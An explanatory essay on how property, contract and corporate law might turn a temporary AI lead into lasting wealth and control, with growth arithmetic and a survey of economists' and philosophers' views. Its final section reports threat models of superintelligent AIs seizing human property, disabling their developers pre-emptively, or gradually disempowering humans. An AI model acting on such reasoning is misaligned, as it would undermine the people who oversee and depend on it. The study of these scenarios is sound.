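# How property and contract law could turn an early AI lead into lasting control

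## What an early AI lead is and how law can preserve its gains

An AI lead is a period, possibly a short one, in which one company or country has much more capable artificial intelligence than everyone else. Whatever the leader acquires during it (profits, land, patents, shares in other companies, long supply contracts) belongs to the leader under ordinary law, and no general rule of property or contract takes it away once rivals have caught up. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers therefore ask whether a lead of a few years could determine who is rich, or who is in charge, for generations. Others expect competition, taxes and politics to spread the gains. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so American law governs most of these holdings.

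### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how long an AI lead lasts. Once such a model matches a company's private product, anybody with enough hardware has the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open model with the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Several flagship open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind.

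Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, on a different index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap in hacking and computer defence. All these figures compare released models, and a laboratory may have reached the same scores months earlier with a model it had not released. The figures also describe the AI of 2026, while much of the argument about lasting control concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody has measured how fast rivals would copy AGI.

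There are still reasons to expect copying. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), points out that the leader has to make each discovery from scratch, while followers only have to imitate it. If a company sells access to its model, customers can train their own models on the output. If it sells a robot, someone can take the robot apart. Davidson thinks a government could slow copying only with a large, well-coordinated effort, and he is very unsure how hard that would be.

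In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when a temporary lead turns into lasting dominance. In a summary of the study, Sytsma notes that Britain's early monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both wore away, but distinguishes rivals catching up in capability from rivals catching up in wealth. For example, a rival could learn to build a model as good as the leader's without acquiring the leader's data centres.

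An AI leader can earn a great deal of money before rivals copy what its models can do. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), open models can now do many of the coding and other tasks that carried the AI company Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Cheap substitutes put pressure on the price of future sales, but they don't reduce revenue already earned. If the leader has spent its profits on land with a good grid connection, or on a third of the shares in a chip supplier, it owns those assets regardless of how its models now compare with others.

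### What "lock-in" means

Writers on the long-term effects of AI call this possible outcome lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how the feature would turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions of similar civilisations, but who still treats things like the weather as chance. A feature could therefore be locked in for years before the people living with it noticed.

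For example, suppose that in 2030 even that observer could not tell which of a dozen companies and states would own most of the world's computing capacity in 2100, but by 2040 could name the owner and expect to be right. Ownership would have become locked in between 2030 and 2040, even if the eventual owner held only a modest share in 2040.

An older definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject it because "impossible" leaves unclear who is unable to make the change. William MacAskill raises a similar worry in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People in power might be able to change course but never do so, and this is one of the central cases the term is meant to cover.

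The choice of definition matters a great deal for legal ownership. A legislature can nearly always tax a fortune, and a founder can give one away, so hardly any legal holding could count as locked in under the "impossible" definition. Under the probability definition, the question is whether anyone with the power to undo the holding is likely to use that power. That question is more useful but harder to answer, and it has no sharp threshold because, as Forethought observes, nobody has a precise test for how much uncertainty must disappear.

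The timescales differ too. Finnveden and colleagues are concerned with millions of years and with institutions that AGI systems would run and defend, while deeds and share registers work over decades, sometimes centuries. But they also argue that a dominant actor would not need to secure permanence at the start. It could first make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to arrange the next few hundred years. Ordinary law could provide security for those first few decades.

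Wealth and control can be locked in separately. Wealth is locked in when the same holders, or their heirs and successors, keep a large share of all assets. Control is locked in when the same people keep deciding how the assets are used. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 held by the other owners, and so controls the company, but has a claim to only a tenth of its profits. Savers in pension funds, by contrast, may together own a large part of the company and decide almost nothing. A tax on dividends would reduce the founder's income but not their votes, so a government worried about control would need a different tool.

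### Property rights, contracts, shares and trusts

A **property right**, which lawyers call a right *in rem*, is a right in a thing that holds against people in general. Merrill and Smith (2001), in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?*, stress that such a right lets its holder exclude a large and indefinite class of other people from the thing. The owner of a data centre can have a court remove a trespasser with whom it has never made any agreement. Ownership of land or machinery by default lasts until the owner sells, abandons or loses the thing. Among rights in ideas, a patent normally runs for twenty years from the filing date, while a trade secret lasts as long as its holder keeps it secret.

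A **contract** is an agreement that courts will enforce, and it ordinarily binds only the people who made it. Suppose a chipmaker has agreed to sell its entire output to an AI company for ten years, then sells some of the chips to someone else. The AI company can sue the chipmaker, but a court will usually award money instead of ordering delivery. The AI company ordinarily cannot claim the chips from a buyer who knew nothing of the deal. The parties choose how long a contract lasts. If they set no term for a continuing supply of goods, American sales law generally lets either side end the arrangement on reasonable notice.

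A **share** is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder can usually vote for directors, receives dividends if the directors declare them, and takes a portion of whatever remains after the creditors are paid if the company winds up. The holder can enforce these rights against the company. The share itself is property, so the holder's title to it is good against everyone. The data centres and patents belong to the company, which is a separate legal person, so shareholders cannot take them. A share lasts as long as the company does, and in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, a company has no end date unless its charter sets one.

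A **trust** separates the management of property from its benefits. Under the Hague Trusts Convention, which Britain adopted in the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, a trust exists when a person, the settlor, places assets under the control of a trustee for the benefit of someone or for a specified purpose. Title is in the trustee's name, or in another's on the trustee's behalf, but under the Convention the assets form a separate fund and "are not a part of the trustee's own estate", so the trustee's personal debts do not reduce the fund.

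The beneficiaries can sue a trustee for breaking the terms, and in common-law countries they can often claim the assets from someone who later receives them, though not from a buyer who paid a fair price and had no notice of the trust. Because beneficiaries have rights against both trustees and third parties, Merrill and Smith's *The property/contract interface* places trusts on the border between property and contract, along with a lender's security over particular assets. By default a trust lasts as long as its terms provide, within the rule against perpetuities, which limits control by past owners. Many American states have loosened or dropped that rule, and it has never stopped a charitable trust from running indefinitely.

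### Pistor's four attributes

The best-known general account of what these instruments have in common is *The Code of Capital* (2019) by Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University. Pistor argues that capital consists of an asset and a legal "code". The asset can be almost anything, such as a field, a promise to pay, an idea for a drug or a string of software. The code consists mainly of contract, property, collateral, trust, corporate and bankruptcy law, and it is mostly private lawyers who adapt it to new assets. Without the code, Pistor argues, most fortunes would have been short-lived. The code gives the asset four attributes.

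*Priority* ranks competing claims to the same asset. It matters most in bankruptcy, when there is not enough to pay everyone. Owners remove what is theirs, secured lenders sell the collateral, and the remaining creditors share what is left. A lender with a mortgage on a data centre, for example, collects from the sale of the building before the operator's unsecured suppliers receive anything.

*Durability* extends that priority over time, chiefly by keeping most creditors away from the asset. If a company owns the data centre, it keeps the building when a shareholder dies or goes bankrupt, because the shareholder's creditors can reach only the shares.

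*Universality* makes the claim enforceable against everyone. The owner of a block of shares can stop anyone else from voting or selling them, including a rival whose AI is now much better. Pistor emphasises that two parties cannot produce this effect by agreement, since an agreement binds only them. Enforcing the claim against strangers requires a state with courts and police.

*Convertibility* is the ability to turn an asset into money. Pistor uses the term more strictly, to mean an explicit or implicit guarantee that the holder can get state money for the asset even when private buyers have disappeared. Ordinary shares rarely come with such a guarantee, but an owner who suspects that the lead is ending can sell listed shares, or borrow against them, and put the proceeds into land.

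For an AI leader, convertibility may matter more than durability. Law can preserve a claim to an asset for a century without preserving the asset's value, and a building full of obsolete chips is worth little no matter how secure its owner's title is. Pistor argues that convertibility lets holders of financial assets keep past gains when others in the market no longer value those assets. *The Political Economy of Private Law*, a critical discussion of Pistor's book, objects that the book uses "wealth creation" sometimes to mean producing wealth and sometimes to mean durably owning it. The objection is fair, but only the second meaning matters for whether early gains would last.

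If the four attributes come from the state, the state can withdraw them. Pistor's example is rural land in Britain, which had special durability for centuries but lost it in the late nineteenth century. But owners can often choose which country's law applies to them. They may incorporate in one country and sign contracts under the law of another, and most states will enforce the result. English and New York law are the dominant choices. A country that changes its own rules may therefore no longer reach much of the wealth it hoped to cover. Data centres are an exception because they must be physically located in some country.

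### What people disagree about

If competition wears away the gains from an early AI lead, there is little for law to preserve. Sytsma describes two camps in the economic dispute over whether this will happen. One expects AGI to spread like earlier technologies, with only the speed uncertain. The other thinks a leader could entrench itself permanently. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) make a related argument about private fortunes, that inequality would probably grow without end if machines fully replaced human labour. Much then depends on whether early holders keep earning higher returns on their wealth than everyone else.

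In *Dos Capital*, a reply to that essay, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists its assumptions. One is that people will respect private property claims indefinitely and "at unlimited scale". This is a large assumption. Courts protect a billionaire's shares today in a society where most people also own something or earn a wage, and it is unclear whether they would still do so if a handful of owners held nearly everything.

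Even people who expect courts to go on enforcing property rights can disagree about how much of an early lead each legal tool would preserve. They can disagree about what a patent or trade secret still protects once rivals find another way to get the same result, whether a founder's voting power survives a sale or the founder's death, how long a supply contract can shut out competitors before it violates antitrust law, and how many generations a trust can last. They also disagree about what happened when governments and courts tried to undo concentrations of wealth by expropriating owners or breaking up companies, including whether the owners ended up poorer.

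In Sytsma's model, a rival that acts while the economic gap is still small does much better than one that waits until the gap is obvious. If the same holds for law, a legislature would have to write safeguards before it was clear whether anyone would need them.

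## Would a temporary lead become a permanent share of wealth?

A few very profitable years make a company richer, but other people's wealth keeps growing too. Whether the gains still matter fifty years later depends on how fast the company's wealth grows after the lead ends, compared with everyone else's. Those who expect early holders' share to keep growing think full automation would remove the mechanism that has limited fortunes until now.

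### What has limited fortunes so far

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, has needed workers to operate it. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so owners who accumulate hammers earn less on each one, while carpenters become more valuable.

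Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* if more capital per worker lowers owners' income relative to wages, and *gross substitutes* if it raises owners' income relative to wages. A review that Trammell and Patel cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. The *capital share*, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% in developed countries, which fits that finding.

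Full automation, as Trammell and Patel use the term, means that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. An extra robot would no longer need a worker to operate it, so the return on robots need not fall as their number grows. The share of income going to owners of capital would approach 100%, and people's incomes would depend on how much capital they owned.

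Ownership is already much more unequal than income. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%.

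If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure because poorer households hold much of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Their figure of 0.95 is an illustration, not the result of a model, and it assumes that everyone saves at the same rate, earns the same return, pays the same tax rate and suffers no sudden losses. By comparison, the highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

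Under those equal conditions, inequality would jump and then stay at the new level. It would keep growing only if the wealthiest kept saving more or earning higher returns than others, and Trammell and Patel expect both. For example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and some fast-growing private companies accept money only from large investors. Today new founders regularly become richer than the owners of old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect that to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing owners can buy and bequeath.

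They make a similar argument about countries. For the past 75 years, poor countries have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and techniques made their underused workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, a country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it had at the start. A country that used an AI lead to build up capital could then stay ahead even after its rivals had equally good models.

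### How much an advantage leaves behind when it ends

Suppose a holder owns a share *s* of all wealth, and their wealth grows faster than everyone else's by a continuously compounded annual rate *d*, written as a decimal. The odds, meaning the ratio of the holder's wealth to everyone else's, start at s/(1 − s). Over *t* years they grow by a factor of e^(dt), where e is about 2.718. The growth rate of the whole economy does not affect the odds, because it raises both sides of the ratio equally.

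A holder with 2% of all wealth has odds of 1 to 49. Owning half means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds must grow 49-fold. The natural logarithm of 49 is about 3.89, so this takes 3.89/0.10, or about 39 years, if *d* is 10 points, and about 195 years if *d* is 2 points.

If the 10-point growth advantage lasts only 20 years, the normal term of a patent, the ratio of the holder's wealth to everyone else's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The holder's share rises from 2% to about 13%. After that, the holder's wealth grows at the same rate as everyone else's, so the share stays at about 13% even though the right has expired.

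| Advantage in growth (*d*) | Share after 5 years | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years | Years to own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.2% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 195 |
| 5 points | 2.6% | 5.3% | 19.9% | 78 |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 13.1% | 75.2% | 39 |
| 30 points | 8.4% | 89.2% | over 99% | 13 |

Every row starts from a 2% share. A five-year lead at 10 points does little. For a short lead to matter much, it has to be extraordinarily profitable, or the holder has to invest the profits in something that keeps outperforming.

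*d* is the difference in how fast wealth grows, which is not the same as the excess return. A founder who earns 10 points more than other people but also spends or gives away 10 points more of their wealth each year has a *d* of zero. Workers' savings from wages also lower *d*. If they add two points a year to the growth of everyone else's wealth, a holder with an excess return of two points only keeps pace.

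*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which wage earners buy shares with part of their pay, and these purchases stop wealth from accumulating without limit. If full automation made wages a negligible part of income, the purchases would nearly stop, and the same excess return would produce a larger *d*.

A constant 10-point advantage over decades is a strong assumption, though. Wossnig sets the model's returns to match studies of households, in which yearly returns have a standard deviation of about five points. In the model, an unusually good investor keeps about 92% of their advantage from one year to the next. At that rate, a 10-point advantage halves in a little over eight years, and by the time it has faded away, a 2% share of wealth has grown to just under 7%. In the simulation without redistributive taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 instead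 of climbing towards 1, partly because rich households die out and poorer new ones replace them.

Companies can last indefinitely, so figures for households may understate how long a corporate advantage lasts. But a holder with a third of all wealth can keep a 10-point advantage in returns only by finding above-average investments for that entire third.

Wossnig also simulates a country that imports its AI. The foreign owner of the models collects a licence fee, worth about an eighth of the country's output, and uses part of the money to buy local companies. Foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital, and nearly all of it if the fee grows as automation spreads. The model assumes the fee is permanent, which people who expect strong competition would dispute. If competition eliminated the fee after twenty years, the foreign owners' share would stop growing, but they would still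 own what they had already bought.

Most great fortunes of the past have shrunk relative to the economy. In a June 2026 interview, Patel asked Trammell and the economist Alex Imas why the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything. Trammell answered that heirs squandered fortunes and foundations spent them. Patel added that before index funds it was hard to buy a share of the whole economy, and that a small fraction of the assets that existed a century ago accounts for most of the value created today. Families that missed those few investments fell behind.

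In the formula, *d* was negative, but a negative *d* can take a long time to undo a gain. If the wealth of the holder with 13% grew two percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's, its share would take a century to fall back to 2%.

An owner might also use one advantage to secure the next. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and gives the example of a world government whose leaders can at first guarantee their hold on power for only ten years. In that time they find a way to secure the next twenty years, and during those twenty they secure another forty.

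The same could happen with wealth. For example, a company might use the profits from a patent to buy land and electricity supplies, then use the income from those to buy a controlling stake in a chipmaker. Each purchase would have to keep *d* above zero for longer than the last one did. That is harder for an owner than for a government, which can rewrite a law that threatens it. An owner has to persuade someone else to rewrite the law and depends on courts that someone else runs. MacAskill's argument establishes that a short period of security can be enough, but it gives no reason to think that each period will be longer than the one before.

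### Why competition might keep the advantage small

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts much of this reasoning but not its conclusion. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but argues that a share of 70% is very different from one of 100%. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour.

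Unlimited growth requires that one more machine is always worth building, however many there are. Its return has to cover its loss of value plus the reward savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year. Fast progress makes this harder because last year's hardware becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year and savers want 3%, new machines have to keep earning 33% a year forever. If returns ever drop below that, investors stop adding capital and the capital share levels off, at perhaps 70% or 80%.

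Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move quickly from easy substitution to an economy in which labour earns almost nothing. But 33% may not be hard to reach with the technology they have in mind. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in six months would far exceed it, and Trammell and Patel discuss interest rates of 100%. The disagreement is about the productivity of machines that nobody has built yet, so present-day estimates can't settle it.

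Trammell was less definite in the interview with Patel, where he said that the effect of full automation on the overall capital share is ambiguous. People might get their fill of machine-made goods so quickly that they spend most of their money on things they want a human to do, such as delivering a diagnosis in person. His main prediction is still that machines will keep producing new kinds of goods for people to want.

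However, an early leader's share of wealth can grow without the capital share reaching 100%. It can grow even if workers still earn a third of all income, provided *d* stays positive. Albrecht's argument matters more for the leader's own assets. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, $100 billion of them will be worth about $17 billion after five years. The leader has to reinvest heavily to maintain its wealth, or move its money into assets that last.

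Machines may also raise output less than one would expect from the number of tasks they can do. In a growth model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation speeds up growth only slowly because of "weak links". Even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks, the tasks that people still do hold back total output.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call AI transformative, but think the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years.

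If customers adopt AI more slowly than rivals catch up, a leader may have little time to profit from its advantage. Suppose a new model could save hospitals a great deal of money, but hospitals need five years to reorganise their work around it and rivals can match it within one. Most of the savings would then arrive when hospitals can choose between several suppliers, so the leader couldn't charge much for the model. But slow adoption could also help the leader, since a hospital that has spent years building its systems around one company's model may be reluctant to switch.

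A leader could stay ahead for longer if its AI took over the work of AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but doubt it is close. They see AI improving rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. Such results go out of date quickly, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

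### How fast rivals catch up

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind for more than two years, without a clear trend. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. On 3 December 2026, the best open model had been out for a month and was 93 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its index in an earlier analysis and four months for 2026.

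These figures may make the followers look better than they are. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4–6 months where the test questions are public but 8–10 months where they are private, probably because developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not.

Ten months is still very short compared with the times in the table above. Even if the leader's wealth grew 100 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a 2% share would rise only to about 4.5% in ten months.

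But the lag measures how long each *model* stays ahead, and a company can stay ahead for much longer by releasing new ones. In Raschka's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first proprietary model to reach the score that Amazon's open model Ergo later matched, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model. Rivals took two to six months to match each Anthropic model, but by then Anthropic had released a newer one. On 3 December, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of all.

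The newsletter Interconnects argues that the market generally works this way. Once open models can do a task, it becomes very cheap, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Many customers keep paying for the best model available. The leader may earn high profits for as long as it keeps renewing its lead, even though it never has a monopoly on anything for long.

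Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has some evidence that open models could do better than that. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. But that length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and a small change in either trend would alter that date a lot.

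An early lead also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep the profits. Imas points out that nearly everyone uses both electricity and social media, but most of the benefits of electricity went to the people and businesses that used it, while social media platforms kept much of the money. Trammell and Patel note that railway companies received only a small part of the growth that railways made possible, and that most of it went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains could now carry. Patel told Trammell and Imas that he hopes AI companies will become like electricity suppliers, because ordinary investors and poor countries would then share in the gains.

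### Which observations would favour each view

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve economic indicators that should move if AI starts to replace labour across the economy. In July 2026 the Lab rated two as strong evidence of such a change, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence. Growth in output and productivity was still within its usual range.

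The capital share was one of the two strong signals, but it is weaker evidence than that label suggests. The Lab compares each indicator with the value expected if the trend before 2020 had flattened out at its 2010 level. An indicator that keeps rising as it did before AI can therefore count as strong evidence, and the Lab notes that the capital share is continuing its historical upward trend.

A better test of Trammell and Patel's argument is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across its supply chain, including the production of the machines used to make other machines. If an industry could run entirely without workers, that share would be 100%. Trammell told Patel that for American computers and electronics it has long been around 50%, and the Lab finds it flat or falling slightly. A sustained climb towards 100% in even one industry would be important evidence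 that machines had begun to make more machines without human labour, but there was no sign of one by mid-2026.

None of this would show who was getting the money, which requires evidence from the leading companies. A large *d* would be plausible if a leader's profit margins stayed high for years after open models had matched its earlier products, and the same company kept being first to each new ability. It would not be plausible if margins collapsed within months of each open release, or if a different company took the lead every year. If profits rose among businesses that use AI and fell among those that sell it, that would suggest AI is more like electricity than social media.

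Once a lead is over, the former leader's share of wealth depends on how fast its wealth grows compared with everyone else's. If the two grow at the same rate, the share stays permanently at the size it has reached. If the leader's wealth grows faster, the share keeps rising. Either outcome would be hard to see at first. A holder with 2% of all wealth, growing two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, would have only 2.2% five years later.

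## Would legal ownership hold, and should it?

Holders' shares would keep growing only if they kept the assets. Whether courts and governments would keep protecting a fortune made during an AI lead is a separate question from whether they should. Someone could reasonably believe that a founder's fortune will be safe for a century, that this would be unjust, and that it would do nothing for a person with no savings. But people often answer the two questions together, and add that secure ownership would provide for everyone because most people own something.

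### Bostrom's case for secure ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary companies should develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. In Bostrom's main example, a single listed company, "AGI Corp", leads the work, and even rival states may buy a stake, perhaps up to 20% each. He thinks present arrangements are fairly close to this, so the proposal is largely an argument against nationalising AI.

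He gives three reasons. First, property and company law have a long record, so they may hold up better than a new institution created for AGI. Second, wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal stake in defending the company's rights, and rival states could share in the profits instead of trying to sabotage the project. Third, the plan is feasible, because AI companies and their investors would prefer it to nationalisation and nobody would have to negotiate a treaty first.

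Bostrom expects AGI companies to need this support. American defence contractors protect themselves from their government by lobbying and by placing factories in politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs, so it would have to find its allies among its shareholders. (He also suggests legal and technical devices that would make seizure difficult, such as keeping some data centres abroad.)

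One reader objected that the US government under Donald Trump could not credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets, and that the yield on 30-year US government bonds was not very high by historical standards. But bond yields mostly reflect confidence that a government will pay its debts, and are little evidence of whether it would leave the most powerful company in the world alone.

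Bostrom also argues that open investment would be more equal than nationalisation. He puts the Gini coefficient for global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, a coefficient of 0.96.

The lower figure describes shares in general, and ownership of AI companies is probably more concentrated. When Bostrom was writing, in June 2025, a few people held controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private and open mainly to large investors. A little more concentration would close the gap. If 1% of the world's people held 97% of the shares in AI companies, the coefficient would be at least 0.96.

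The comparison also treats influence as proportional to shares, but Bostrom's example, which is only an illustration, gives some shares one vote and others 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely too.

Some of the simplifications favour nationalisation. Bostrom doubts that all Americans would have an equal say in a national project, and he points out that governments around the world would tax the profits of a company with foreign shareholders. But a global coefficient doesn't show the effects within the United States. The poorer half of American households own hardly any listed shares, so an equal stake in a national project would be worth far more to them than the right to invest.

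### Why the strong might respect the property of the weak

Bostrom intends his model for the years before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). After that, people's property might depend on whether much stronger AIs chose to respect it.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts with a test for when property rights would not hold. Taking someone's property is worthwhile if V − C > P, where V is the property's value, C is the cost of stealing it, and P is the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Very capable AI would lower both C and P, because it could easily overpower the owner and could use land or electricity much better than the owner could.

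Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, try to keep P high. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can switch it off or retrain it whenever its goals turn out to be wrong. In their game-theoretic model, humans and AIs therefore each do best by disabling the other side first, even though both would be better off at peace. A peace agreement wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make billions of small trades, and both would lose all future trades if they went to war.

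This only works while people have something that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect that to last a long time because of *comparative advantage*. Even if AIs were better at everything, they could gain by hiring people for less valuable tasks and saving their own time for more valuable ones. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, answers that an AI can start another copy of itself, so the time it saves by hiring a person is worth only the cost of running that copy. That may be far less than a person needs to live on.

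The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that we should judge future robots as we would judge the people of a foreign country we might retire to. We would care less about whether they shared our values than about whether they obeyed the law and left our savings alone. If robots used the same body of law to keep the peace among themselves and with us, our "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life in a world we no longer ran.

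A follow-up post, *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the robots might keep to that law. Working people could rob or kill everyone who has retired and no longer have to support them. They don't, partly because it would be hard to organise and partly because each worker would then have to worry about being in the next group. This adds a term, L, for the damage that a seizure does to the takers' own security. Seizure is then worthwhile only if V − C > P + L, and L can be large even when P is zero.

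Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* also relies on L. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, when they have enough votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing, as happened in Russia after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. He argues that if AIs owned property and earned wages, they would have the same reason to leave humans alone.

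In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that AIs could agree to take property only from those who no longer produce anything, so an AI still doing useful work would have no reason to think it was next. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that saved money during its working life would one day be in the same position as the humans, so it would not want such a rule.

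The reply depends on AIs being replaced by newer ones that they regard as strangers. If they could upgrade themselves indefinitely, they would never have to retire. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thought software would be much easier to upgrade, since engineers can inspect its workings and training.

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI became so powerful that it needed nobody else, if AIs could coordinate so well that they had no use for property, or if they all settled on a rule that only AIs could own things. He puts the chance of runaway software progress that could produce a single dominant AI at 5–10%. Hanson's argument is similarly limited because it assumes that robots gain power gradually while living and trading among humans, and violence has been more common between groups that live apart.

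AI property rights might make ownership safer in general but still expropriate whoever is ahead in AI. When Filan asked what humans would still own, Assadi suggested land, chip companies, data companies and basically anything except the AIs themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further by giving every such AI permanent ownership of the computers it needs and of its own weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Under either scheme, a company whose main asset was its models would lose them.

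### What happens to title when power shifts

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz collects reactions from people who think this argument relies far too much on law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compares legal title to an index card waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who also writes about AI risk, says that ownership has not historically held up through changes this large. Kulveit describes the belief that private property "will always be sacred and human" as the next comforting story people tell themselves once they accept that their labour may lose its value.

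Mowshowitz doubts that people will keep respecting property claims however large they become, whether or not voters stay in charge. If voters keep real control while inequality becomes extreme, he expects heavy taxes on the largest fortunes, or confiscation. If voters lose control, the fortunes depend on whoever has taken over, which he thinks would by default be the AIs. His prediction about voters is less certain than it sounds, because American wealth is already very unequal and voters have not confiscated anyone's shares. However, full automation could make wealth far more unequal than it is now.

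A reader of the essay argued that extreme inequality would make property less secure, because people with no stake in the existing order don't defend it. In the formula above, L is close to zero for someone who owns nothing.

Kulveit explains how legal ownership might fail even if nobody set out to abolish it. Owning something often means that a state or company has recorded your claim in a database. That record matters because the state has a monopoly on violence, can find out who is breaking the rules, and is willing to enforce them impartially. In Mowshowitz's summary of Kulveit's view, the human shares of capital and useful military force would first shrink towards nothing. People could then no longer get their way by making threats, and would eventually lose control of the state that enforces their claims.

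The first step in that sequence requires no theft. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares it to the Industrial Revolution, when factory owners started with much less wealth than landowners and quickly overtook them. The landowners could keep all their land and still become less important. Suppose humans began with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%, and the AIs' wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster. After about 46 years, the AIs would own half of everything, and humans would still have valid legal title to all their property.

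Patel suggests in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that AIs might support humans as American workers support the elderly. Someone on a six-figure salary gives roughly 20% of it to old people, mostly because that is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving the country. A reader replied that few if any groups have kept their political power after losing their economic power, citing the European aristocracy. The reader added that governments depend on workers today but would not if machines did the work.

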